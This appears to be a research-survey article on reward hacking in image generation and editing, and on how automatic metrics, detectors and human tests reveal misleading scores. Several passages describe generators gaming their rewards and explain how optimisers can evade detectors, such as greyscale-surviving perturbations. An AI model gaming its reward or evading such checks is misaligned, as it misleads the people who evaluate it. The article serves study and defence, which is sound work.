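Each reward mainly improved measures of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and a beauty score but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. This run's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the object and prompt scores but lowered those for beauty and human preference. Three broader measures, including one meant to cover both quality and prompt matching, did not rise consistently under any reward.

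Models trained on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, while those trained on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Clark and colleagues found in 2023 that HPS encouraged colourful but less photorealistic pictures. They used a different generator and trained it by following the reward's gradient, so the strong colour probably comes from the reward itself.

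The model produced distorted objects whichever reward it was trained on. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The rewards did little to penalize such errors. For instance, HPS gave the undistorted picture the higher score in only 53% of 202 pairs.

### Do the trained models end up worse?

The trained models end up better by some measures. Hong and colleagues also tested them on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures. The table gives the realism ratings for Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, including runs in which an extra reward penalised visible artifacts.

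| Reward | 1 billion weights | With artifact penalty | 7 billion weights | With artifact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained on rewards) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Training on each reward made the smaller model's pictures more realistic, even without the penalty. The smaller model trained on HPS also matched its prompts better on this benchmark (0.296 against 0.242), even though its detector and ORM scores had fallen during training. So training gave the smaller model new faults but improved it overall, at least as scored by GPT-4o.

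With the larger model, however, training on HPS alone or the detector alone made the pictures less realistic than the original model's. One possible reason is that a weak generator has so much room for improvement that even a crude reward helps, while a stronger generator is easier to make worse. Two model sizes are too few to establish this.

The artifact penalty raised realism in every run. It comes from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

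$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}} + p_{\text{yes}}}$$

Hong and colleagues needed only about 200 labelled pictures, because they left the model unchanged and had a program improve the wording of the question. The penalty usually lowered beauty ratings in the runs that used HPS. Ratings for the smaller model trained on HPS alone fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which the researchers attribute to less saturated colours.

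Combining different kinds of rewards helped less reliably. Adding the detector to HPS made training steadier and moderately improved both groups of measures, but the pictures stayed oversaturated because the model still gained most by raising HPS. Zhao and colleagues' editor failed for a similar reason, because one of its two ratings was much easier to raise.

### Limiting how far training can go

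A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original version. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and the KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions of pictures differ. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each picture by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Take the copied photograph and the weak edit, with rewards of 0.50 and 0.45. If $\beta$ is 0.1, copying becomes $e^{0.5}$, or 1.6, times as likely relative to the weak edit as it was before training. A capable editor rarely returns its input, so copying would stay rare. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is 148.

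The penalty for moving away from the original model limits how much the model can respond to the reward, but does not change which picture the reward favours. It holds back real improvements too. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original model usually does not score very well on the reward, so staying near it slows learning and discourages the search for better pictures. Its method varies the strength of the penalty and rewards diversity. The paper reports less reward hacking without slower learning, judged partly by measures not used in training.

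Another approach is to make the reward harder to raise through tiny changes. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare following a reward's gradient to an adversarial attack, because both can raise a score greatly without a visible improvement. They replace the reward of a picture with the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of it, which they approximate with one step against the gradient:

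$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\Big(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert}\Big)$$

A high score that depends on a faint pattern drops sharply after this step, so the generator gets little reward for producing the pattern. The method resembles robust training but leaves the reward model unchanged, so it doesn't need a larger model or more human ratings. Kim and Sim also apply a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights, and find that the two methods work best together. In one of their examples, ordinary training raised HPS while other measures and visible quality declined. Training with the flattened reward improved all the measures.

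To test the explanation, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and measured the reward's sharpness, meaning the average drop from $r(x)$ to $\tilde r(x)$. As sharpness rose, the scores from two other preference models fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the measurements were taken over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily over that time will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

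Flattening should do little against an editor that copies its input or a generator that draws shadows. The reward for these outputs does not depend on a faint pattern, so a small change to the pixels would hardly lower it.

### Can a better reward model prevent the problem?

A more accurate reward model leaves fewer errors to exploit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL to rate edits, using ratings and explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. EditScore writes out its reasoning before it gives a rating, and averaging four such ratings makes the result steadier. It rates the meaning of an edit (including whether the rest of the picture stayed the same) separately from its visual quality, and combines the two as a geometric mean:

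$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{meaning}} \cdot S_{\text{quality}}}$$

Like Zhao and colleagues' product, this gives no reward if the rating for meaning is zero, however clean the picture looks.

Luo and colleagues trained an image editor, OmniGen2, with several reward models. Before training, its overall score on GEdit-Bench was 6.28. Training on ratings from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL changed the score to 6.22 with the 7-billion-weight version and 6.42 with the 72-billion-weight version. Training with EditScore, a specialised reward model with 7 billion weights, raised it to 6.68, close to the 6.73 reached with GPT-4.1. Specialising the reward model therefore helped more than making it ten times larger. The set-up also included a small penalty for departing from the original model ($\beta$ = 0.04), so the stability of the training may not be due to EditScore alone.

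Greater accuracy does not always make a reward model more useful for training. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of EditScore on the same edits, one with ratings from GPT-4.1 and the other with ratings from GPT-5, which agreed better with people. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the one based on GPT-4.1 led to a slightly better editor (6.38 against 6.29), which the researchers attribute to the wider spread of its ratings. But group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, so stretching the scale alone would change nothing. A wider spread could help only by separating good attempts from bad ones more clearly. The difference between the editors is also small enough that it may be due to chance.

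EditScore also misjudges some edits. In one example, the instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but left severe orange artifacts on the cat, and EditScore still gave the edit 22 out of 25. Training on such ratings would do little to teach an editor to carry out the harder half of an instruction.

### Counting missing and unwanted changes separately

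In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced ratings with lists of mistakes. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor, with groups of 16 attempts at each edit. A vision-language model compares each attempt with the source photograph and lists the requested changes that are missing and any unrequested changes. A language model then merges the group's lists so that two descriptions of the same mistake count once, and the vision-language model checks every attempt against the merged lists. The two rewards are minus the number of missing changes and minus the number of unwanted changes.

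The training converts each reward to an advantage within the group before adding the two, with weights of 0.3 for missing changes and 0.7 for unwanted ones. A made-up group of three attempts shows why the order matters:

| Attempt | Missing changes | Unwanted changes | Counts added first | Advantages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.47 |
| Careful edit | 0 | 2 | −1.4 | 0.70 |
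| Careless edit | 1 | 8 | −5.9 | −1.17 |

If the program adds the counts first, copying ranks highest, because the number of unwanted changes varies much more and largely determines the total. If the program instead measures each count against its own spread, the careful edit ranks highest. But if the careful edit had made four unwanted changes instead of two, copying would have ranked highest under both methods.

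Chen and colleagues trained the editor with several versions of the reward. They graded the results with EditScore on a scale from 0 to 10 and averaged the scores over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average EditScore |
|---|---|
| None (untrained editor) | 5.21 |
| Both counts, advantages added | 5.88 |
| Both counts added first | 4.35 |
| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Unwanted changes only | about 0 |
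| EditScore's own ratings for following the instruction and for consistency | 3.78 |

Penalising only missing changes led the editor to alter too much of the photograph. Penalising only unwanted changes led it to produce noise after about 170 steps, although a copy of the photograph would also have avoided the penalty. The vision-language model found no unwanted changes in the noise, which was wrong because noise destroys the whole photograph. The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was instead the fault of the formula, since a copied photograph deserves a high rating for consistency.

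The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, training on two of EditScore's ratings made the editor worse as measured by EditScore. When Luo and colleagues trained the same editor on the complete score, its GEdit-Bench result rose from 6.15 to 6.87. The complete score also includes a rating for visual quality, and leaving it out may have allowed the pictures to deteriorate. But the two experiments also used different training data and algorithms, so the missing rating is only one possible cause.

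Chen and colleagues' best editor improved mainly by doing more of what users asked. EditScore's rating for following the instruction rose from 6.60 to 7.35, while its rating for consistency barely changed, from 8.36 to 8.31. Measured directly on 600 examples, pixels outside the target area changed 8.4% less than with the untrained editor. That is a modest gain for a method designed to prevent unwanted changes, though the editor was also carrying out more of each request.

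Ten people also compared this editor with the one trained on EditScore's two ratings, using the same 60 examples. They preferred the editor trained on counts in 61% of the comparisons and the other in 23%, and called the rest ties. Applying the method to OmniGen2 raised its average EditScore on three benchmarks from 5.06 to 5.59. People preferred the trained version in 54% of comparisons and the original in 29%.

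## Which automatic tests show that a score is misleading?

The most informative automatic test is to score the picture again with a model that was not used in the optimisation and that has different training data and a different design from the one that was. Scoring unedited pictures and noise shows how much of the score can be reached without editing, and mild changes to a picture can reveal that its score depends on faint patterns. These tests can show that a high score is misleading, but passing them does not prove that the picture has the intended meaning. They are also less reliable when pictures are optimised to pass them.

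### A second model

A real cat in an image should raise the cat score of any good classifier, while a pattern that exploits one network's quirks should raise only that network's score. A large gap between the scores from the optimised model and those from held-out models is therefore a warning. For example, AlexNet accepted the counterfactual images in 98% of cases, but held-out models accepted them in at most 10%. Another warning is a reward that rises during a generator's training while measures outside the reward fall.

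Agreement from a held-out model is harder to interpret, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) links transfer to the alignment of the two models' gradients. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this alignment. If the cosine is 0.1, a small step along the optimised model's gradient raises the held-out score a tenth as much as a step of the same length along the held-out model's own gradient. Anyone choosing a held-out model can measure the cosine on a few pictures first. Two random directions in the space of 224 by 224 colour images typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.1 would indicate many shared patterns.

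A network with random weights would also have a cosine near zero, but it would be useless as a checker. A good checker must recognise the content in genuine pictures as well as reject the failures. Suppose 100 pictures have high scores, 50 of them show what the text asked for, and the checker accepts 45 of those 50. If it also accepts 5 of the failures, 90% of the accepted pictures are genuine. If it resembles the optimised model and accepts 30 of the failures, only 60% are genuine. Rejections are still useful in the second case, since only 5 of the 25 rejected pictures are genuine.

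A checker trained on different data is more useful because networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. A different design also helps. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN, an image-text model built quite differently from CLIP, had some resistance to adversarial images made with CLIP. Using several versions of CLIP as checkers is less helpful. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes one perturbation that works on many images, choosing which CLIP models to optimise against at each step. This perturbation transfers to other models, kinds of image and tasks, so five CLIP models that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

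To check an edit guided by CLIP, an object detector or a classifier trained on labelled photographs is a better choice than a vision-language model. A vision-language model may be less independent than it appears, because many of them use CLIP's image network, as Ganz and Elad (2024) note in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*. Even a checker very different from CLIP can miss a visible shortcut. For example, any model that can read may accept a picture that contains the written word "cat" instead of the animal.

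### Unedited pictures and noise

A CLIP score of 0.27 can mislead unless it is compared with the original photograph's score. Ganz and Elad tested edits by Imagic, a strong diffusion-based editor, on TEdBench, a set of text-guided editing tasks. They scored the edits, the unedited photographs and plain noise against the requested descriptions. They then used an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness steps, lowering the scores of the good edits and raising those of the photographs and noise. The table also includes CLIP-JEM, their own robust version of CLIP.

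| Picture | CLIP | CLIP after attack | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Without an attack, ordinary CLIP correctly ranks the edit first, the unedited photograph second and noise last, but the differences are small. The unedited photograph gets 90% of the edit's score, so an editor that learned to return its input would look nearly as good as Imagic on average score alone. Noise scores 0.203, and the unedited photograph's score is 71% of the way from there to the edit's.

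After the attack, both the unedited photograph and the noise score higher than Imagic's edits. A baseline computed on ordinary pictures therefore shows that the scale is inflated, but not how high an optimiser could raise the score of a picture that lacks the requested change.

CLIP-JEM still ranks the edit and the unedited photograph in the correct order under attack, though the gap between their scores shrinks from 0.021 to 0.009. Ganz and Elad trained it on two kinds of difficult image. The first kind had small adversarial changes that lowered the score for the correct caption. They made the second kind by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the model's own score for a text, then trained the model to give these images low scores. CLIP-JEM's scores also fell steadily as they mixed more noise into Imagic's edits, whereas ordinary CLIP scored some of the noisier versions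 higher.

### Noise with excellent quality scores

A more demanding baseline is the best-scoring noise that an optimiser can find. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, applied it to the Inception Score and FID. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\, \Vert\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ gives Inception's label probabilities for one picture and $p(y)$ is their average over all pictures. If Inception labels every picture with certainty and $K$ labels are equally common, the score is $K$. Alfarra and colleagues therefore picked a random label for each noise picture and optimised the pixels until Inception predicted it.

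At CIFAR-10 size, this noise scored 94.9, while the real photographs scored 11.5. The real photographs show only ten kinds of object, but Inception could assign the noise images labels from all 1,000 of its classes. At ImageNet size, the noise scored 136.8 and real photographs scored 250.7.

FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of Inception's features for real pictures ($R$) and generated ones ($G$):

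$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_R - \mu_G \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

The researchers lowered the FID of noise pictures by giving each one nearly the same features as one real photograph, so that the means and covariances of the features matched too. The noise reached an FID of 1.05 on ImageNet, lower than the 2.43 of Ho and Salimans's guided generator at a smaller image size. The researchers also raised the FID of real photographs from 0 to 7,929 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is less than 3 brightness steps.

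Given these results, a good FID is weak evidence for pictures made with the help of Inception or a similar classifier. Generators do not usually optimise Inception's features directly, so the results do not imply that published FID values are generally wrong.

Alfarra and colleagues then replaced Inception with a robustly trained version to create a new measure, R-FID. With the same budget of 0.01, the attack raised R-FID only to 4.5. With a budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, the optimised change still raised it to 92.1, more than the 61.3 produced by easily visible random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

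### Changes that real content should survive

Mild changes such as crops and flips, which help to steer an optimiser away from faint patterns, can also expose such patterns in a finished picture, but they work less well on stronger patterns. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested this on CLIP as a classifier, using 16 datasets. Attacks of 1 brightness step per value reduced its average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%. Averaging over nine flipped and cropped views of each picture raised it to 33.3%, although the result varied widely between runs. With attacks of 4 steps, averaging raised it only to 7.8%.

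In *FoCLIP* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues propose removing the colour. They first made pictures with misleadingly high CLIP scores, extending Freiberger and colleagues' search for one picture that matches many texts. For texts $c_1, \dots, c_N$, their method minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s(x, c_i) \;+\; \alpha\, \text{Var}_i\big(s(x, c_i)\big) \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(x - b_u) + \text{ReLU}(b_l - x)\big]$$

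The first term raises the average score, and the second keeps the scores for the different texts close together. The third penalises pixel values above $b_u$ or below $b_l$, normally 1 and 0. The researchers say this term preserves visual quality, but it does not compare the picture with the original.

In one experiment, researchers started from a picture of sunflowers and optimised it for the titles of ten famous artworks. They reported an average gain in CLIP score of 42.7%. The highest score was 0.709, for the Mona Lisa. On sets of 25 to 100 ImageNet classes, the average gain was 27.3%.

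When they converted the optimised pictures to greyscale, the scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Pictures made with three of Freiberger and colleagues' methods also lost much of their score, so the weakness is not peculiar to FoCLIP. The test measures the average change

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big| s(x, c_i) - s(\text{Gray}(x), c_i) \big|$$

and flags a high-scoring picture if $D(x)$ exceeds one threshold and $D(x)/s(x)$ exceeds another. Applied to typical scores, the average losses show how this works. An optimised picture that scores 0.66 would fall to 0.24, so $D$ is 0.42 and the ratio 0.63. A photograph that scores 0.30 would fall to 0.27, which gives 0.03 and 0.09. The ratio alone would also flag a picture that fell from 0.05 to 0.02, although it never had a high score.

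The test was right 91% of the time on pictures from 25 ImageNet classes and one optimised version of each picture. That figure may be optimistic, because Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the score distributions and describe no separate test set. Testing on equal numbers of real and optimised pictures also overstates how useful a detector would be in practice. If it errs on 9% of both kinds and only 1 picture in 100 is optimised, about 10 of every 11 flags are false alarms.

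Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test pictures optimised to pass their test. They argue that an attacker would have to keep the score high and the greyscale loss small, which are conflicting aims. But an optimiser could maximise the sum of the colour and greyscale scores. A perturbation that changes red, green and blue equally at each pixel also survives conversion to greyscale. In the linear estimate, restricting the search to such perturbations keeps half of the possible gain if the three colours' gradients have equal size and unrelated signs, so evasion would be harder but still possible.

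The greyscale test can also reject a successful edit. If the request was for purple hair, converting the image to greyscale removes the evidence that the editor complied.

### Unusual stability under random noise

Xing and colleagues found another sign of optimisation, which doesn't require a text. They add random noise $n$ to a picture and measure how far its CLIP embedding $f(x)$ moves, relative to the embedding's length:

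$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x + n) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Attacked pictures moved less than clean ones under noise of up to 1 or 4 brightness steps, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". As the noise grew larger, attacked pictures moved disproportionately more, while the movement of clean pictures grew more steadily. These measurements, on 100 pictures from each dataset, contradict earlier work by Wu and colleagues, which found attacked pictures more sensitive to small noise.

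The explanation is less certain than the measurement. Xing and colleagues suggest that an attack changes an image in the directions that affect its embedding most, and that random noise has little effect in those directions. But if the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel value, the embedding's average squared movement is approximately $\sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$, where $J$ contains the embedding's gradients. A strong response in one direction increases this average, so it can't by itself explain why an embedding moves less.

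A defence based on this finding adds noise of up to 4 brightness steps to a picture. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, the program changes the picture further to push its embedding away from its current position. This raised average accuracy on pictures attacked with 1 brightness step from 2.7% to 39.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise without the push gave 3.9% accuracy on the attacked pictures.

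The threshold detects attacks better on some datasets than on others. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the defence gave the same accuracy as random noise alone, so it seems to have left nearly all of them alone. On clean ImageNet photographs, it lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%, so it must have treated many of them as attacked. All the attacks only made the correct label less likely, so it is unclear whether pictures optimised to match a text are also unusually stable. The researchers describe how an attacker could take the defence into account, but report no results for such an attack.

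### Metrics built to resist optimisation

Researchers can make the score harder to exploit instead of checking each picture for signs of an attack. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the channel weights of LPIPS on adversarially changed pictures. For nearly all the photographs they tried, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 had pushed the ordinary LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level that earlier work treats as visible. R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly.

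Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their network $f$ never moves an embedding further than the picture itself has moved, and all its embeddings have length 1. The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine between two embeddings, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by

$$\big|\langle f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1),\, f(x_2) \rangle\big| \;\leq\; \lVert f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1) \rVert_2 \;\leq\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

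This guarantee is exact but covers only very small changes. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one brightness step gives $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ = 1.52, and $d$ can never exceed 2 anyway. In another test, LipSim judged which of two pictures was closer to a third. Its answer both agreed with people and provably could not change in 66% of cases for perturbations of total size 36/255, and in 23% for 108/255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, even the larger perturbation changes each value by less than a third of a brightness step.

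*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares these measures with versions of CLIP whose image network was robustly trained. The table shows how often each agreed with people's choices. NIGHTS contains whole synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose or the number of objects, and BAPPS contains the small distorted patches used to develop LPIPS. The attack changed each pixel value in the reference picture by up to 4 brightness steps.

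| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, two versions | 90.6–92.3% | 74.3–81.9% | 19.0–26.8% |

In these tests, where guessing would score about 50%, DreamSim agreed best with people on unaltered pictures but failed almost completely under attack. It combines three networks and is trained on human choices. The robust versions of CLIP were more accurate than ordinary CLIP even without an attack, but on BAPPS an attacker could still reverse most of their judgments.

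The result for R-LPIPS also depends heavily on the attack. In its developers' own tests on BAPPS, R-LPIPS agreed with people 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of distortion, when an attack changed one of the two distorted patches by up to 8 steps. The later test changed the reference patch, which affects both comparisons, and agreement fell to 7% with changes of up to 4 steps.

A robust metric helps only with faint patterns. It can show that an editor returned its input almost unchanged, because the distance between the two images will be close to zero. A large distance shows that the picture changed, but not whether it has the intended meaning.

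### When the test becomes the objective

If a program can compute a test as a number $t(x)$, an optimiser can usually add it to the original score:

$$\max_x\ s(x) + \lambda\, t(x)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) defeated ten published detectors of adversarial examples by constructing a suitable loss for each. The detectors relied on properties that seemed intrinsic to adversarial examples but belonged only to the ones that existing attacks produced.

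A detector can also be retrained on new attacks, although an attacker can then optimise against the new version. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that 20 further optimisation steps against its detector reduced the share of attacked pictures the detector caught to 50.67%. After retraining on newly attacked pictures, it caught 95.74%. The retrained detector also caught over 98% of pictures from an attack that combined the classifier's loss with the detector's, except at one extreme weighting.

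*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes a more resistant detector. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to 85% at worst under two attacks designed to evade it. But such a figure is reliable only if the attacks are well designed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose developers tested it using an attack with a poorly chosen loss. The attack used its limited budget to raise the scores of all the detectors except the true class's, although it needed to fool only one. The 85% rate is therefore an upper limit on the first detector's rate under the best possible attack.

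A better metric can strengthen an attack. When R-LPIPS replaced LPIPS as the limit on how different an adversarial example could look, the accuracy of one classifier trained to withstand perceptual attacks fell from 26.6% to 4.3% with one search method and from 9.8% to 0.2% with another.

People who make or edit pictures are usually not trying to evade a test, so a held-out check can work well for them as long as they don't optimize against it. Selecting pictures with the check is a form of optimization, even without gradients. If the check wrongly accepts 1 failed picture in 100, someone who generates 100 independent failures has a 63% chance of getting at least one that passes. Choosing a training checkpoint or a threshold with the same check has a similar effect, so the final evaluation needs a check that nobody used to make those choices.

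## How far can human raters and AI judges settle whether the meaning changed?

Human raters can usually settle whether a picture's meaning changed if they are asked about that change and the test includes suitable controls. AI judges sometimes agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, but they are worse at noticing changes nobody asked for. Their agreement with people on ordinary images is weak evidence that they can grade images optimised to score well with them.

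### What a sound human test needs

If an image-editing program is meant to turn a dog into a cat, raters should say which animal they see, without knowing which program made the picture or how it scored. Asking them which picture looks better would not test the change, because they could prefer a sharp photograph of the unchanged dog. Many researchers use forced choice, in which raters pick from a fixed list of answers, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether a vague answer such as "some kind of pet" counts as a cat.

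A fixed list also lets people guess correctly. If a share $k$ of raters recognise the animal and the rest guess evenly among $n$ labels, the share who choose the right label is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

If raters choose between two labels and those who don't recognise the cat guess at random, 60% correct answers would mean that only 20% recognised it. The human test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore includes a "Cannot tell" option to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

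Unaltered pictures show how often raters make mistakes without any perturbation. Raters also need to see pictures with an equally large but meaningless change, such as random noise. Otherwise, a rise in errors might only mean that the perturbation hid part of the picture. In the same study, nobody sees two altered versions of one image, so raters can't identify it by remembering a clearer version.

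Judges of an edit need to ask at least whether it followed the request and whether it preserved the source. In *IE-Critic-R1*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 15 trained people rate nearly 4,000 edits, with separate ratings for how well each edit matched the instruction and how much of the source it kept. To adjust for strict and lenient raters, they subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings and divided by that person's standard deviation.

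An average can hide disagreement between raters. If half the answers are "cat", it may be that everyone sees a cat in half the pictures, or that half the raters see a cat in every picture. Reporting how often raters agree on the same picture distinguishes these cases.

### Faint perturbations that nudge people's choices

Adversarial perturbations can have some effect on people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They had optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to the networks that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps, which made the changes visible,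 but people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

The main control was the same perturbation flipped upside down, which has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture. On two held-out networks, the adversarial perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on each control.

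| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Accuracy was lower than with the flipped control in 61 of 91 cases, compared with the roughly half we would expect if only the amount of distortion mattered. Elsayed and colleagues also perturbed pictures of unrelated things, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog". People who had to choose between these two wrong labels picked the targeted one more than half the time. The perturbation therefore conveyed something about the target as well as damaging the picture.

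The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same number of participants in each group as the earlier study, so it appears to report the same data rather than an independent replication. The researchers estimate that the adversarial perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. In a further test, 50 people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs had an error rate of 13.5% on adversarial pictures and 8.9% on control pictures. The researchers concede that part of the original effect may come from perturbations covering important details.

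Their new experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

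With a budget of 2 steps, people made the choice the networks predicted 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations made that choice 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all budgets, people's bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. When participants classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 steps. A sensitive comparison can therefore detect an influence on people even when the picture's meaning has not changed. A result just above chance in such a test would be poor evidence that an edit had succeeded.

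### Guessing the label of a meaningless picture

The pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014 seemed meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of them to 200 people and asked which of two labels a machine had given each picture. People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants saw all 48 labels at once and answered "What is this?" for each picture. Zhou and Firestone report that 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

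The 90% is the share of participants counted as agreeing with the network, rather than the share of pictures they agreed on. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone guessing among 48 labels would match the network on one picture on average, so two matches out of 48 counted as agreement. The calculation also included half of the people with exactly one match. If the participants were blindfolded, about 26% would get at least two matches by luck and 37% would get exactly one, so the reported agreement would be about 45% (26% plus half of 37%).

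On average, participants agreed with the network on 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on half or more of the pictures.

These figures also show that people were doing something between recognising the class and guessing blindly. The formula for $k$ gives 48% for the test with two labels and 8% for the one with 48, but it would give the same answer for both if people had only recognised the class or guessed blindly. Partial clues such as colour can rule out a random alternative without identifying the class.

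Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing alternative labels that shared visible features with the picture. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers picked the alternatives by their own judgment to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a typical rate. But the network was more than 99% confident in its label with all the other ImageNet classes available.

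A few of the pictures show their class, such as the one labelled "chain-link fence", which most people would recognise. But in the first experiment with 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues also compared different evolved pictures for the same ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the most recognisable picture of each class and below chance for the least recognisable. A test on a few selected pictures can therefore find agreement above or below chance, depending on which pictures are chosen.

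### Small changes that people do see

Changes made with a robust classifier can alter what people see much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. The budget limited the overall size of the change to 30, where the distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, it allows an average change of

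$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 of 255 brightness steps. This is visible, but Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of the same size leaves people's recognition of objects intact.

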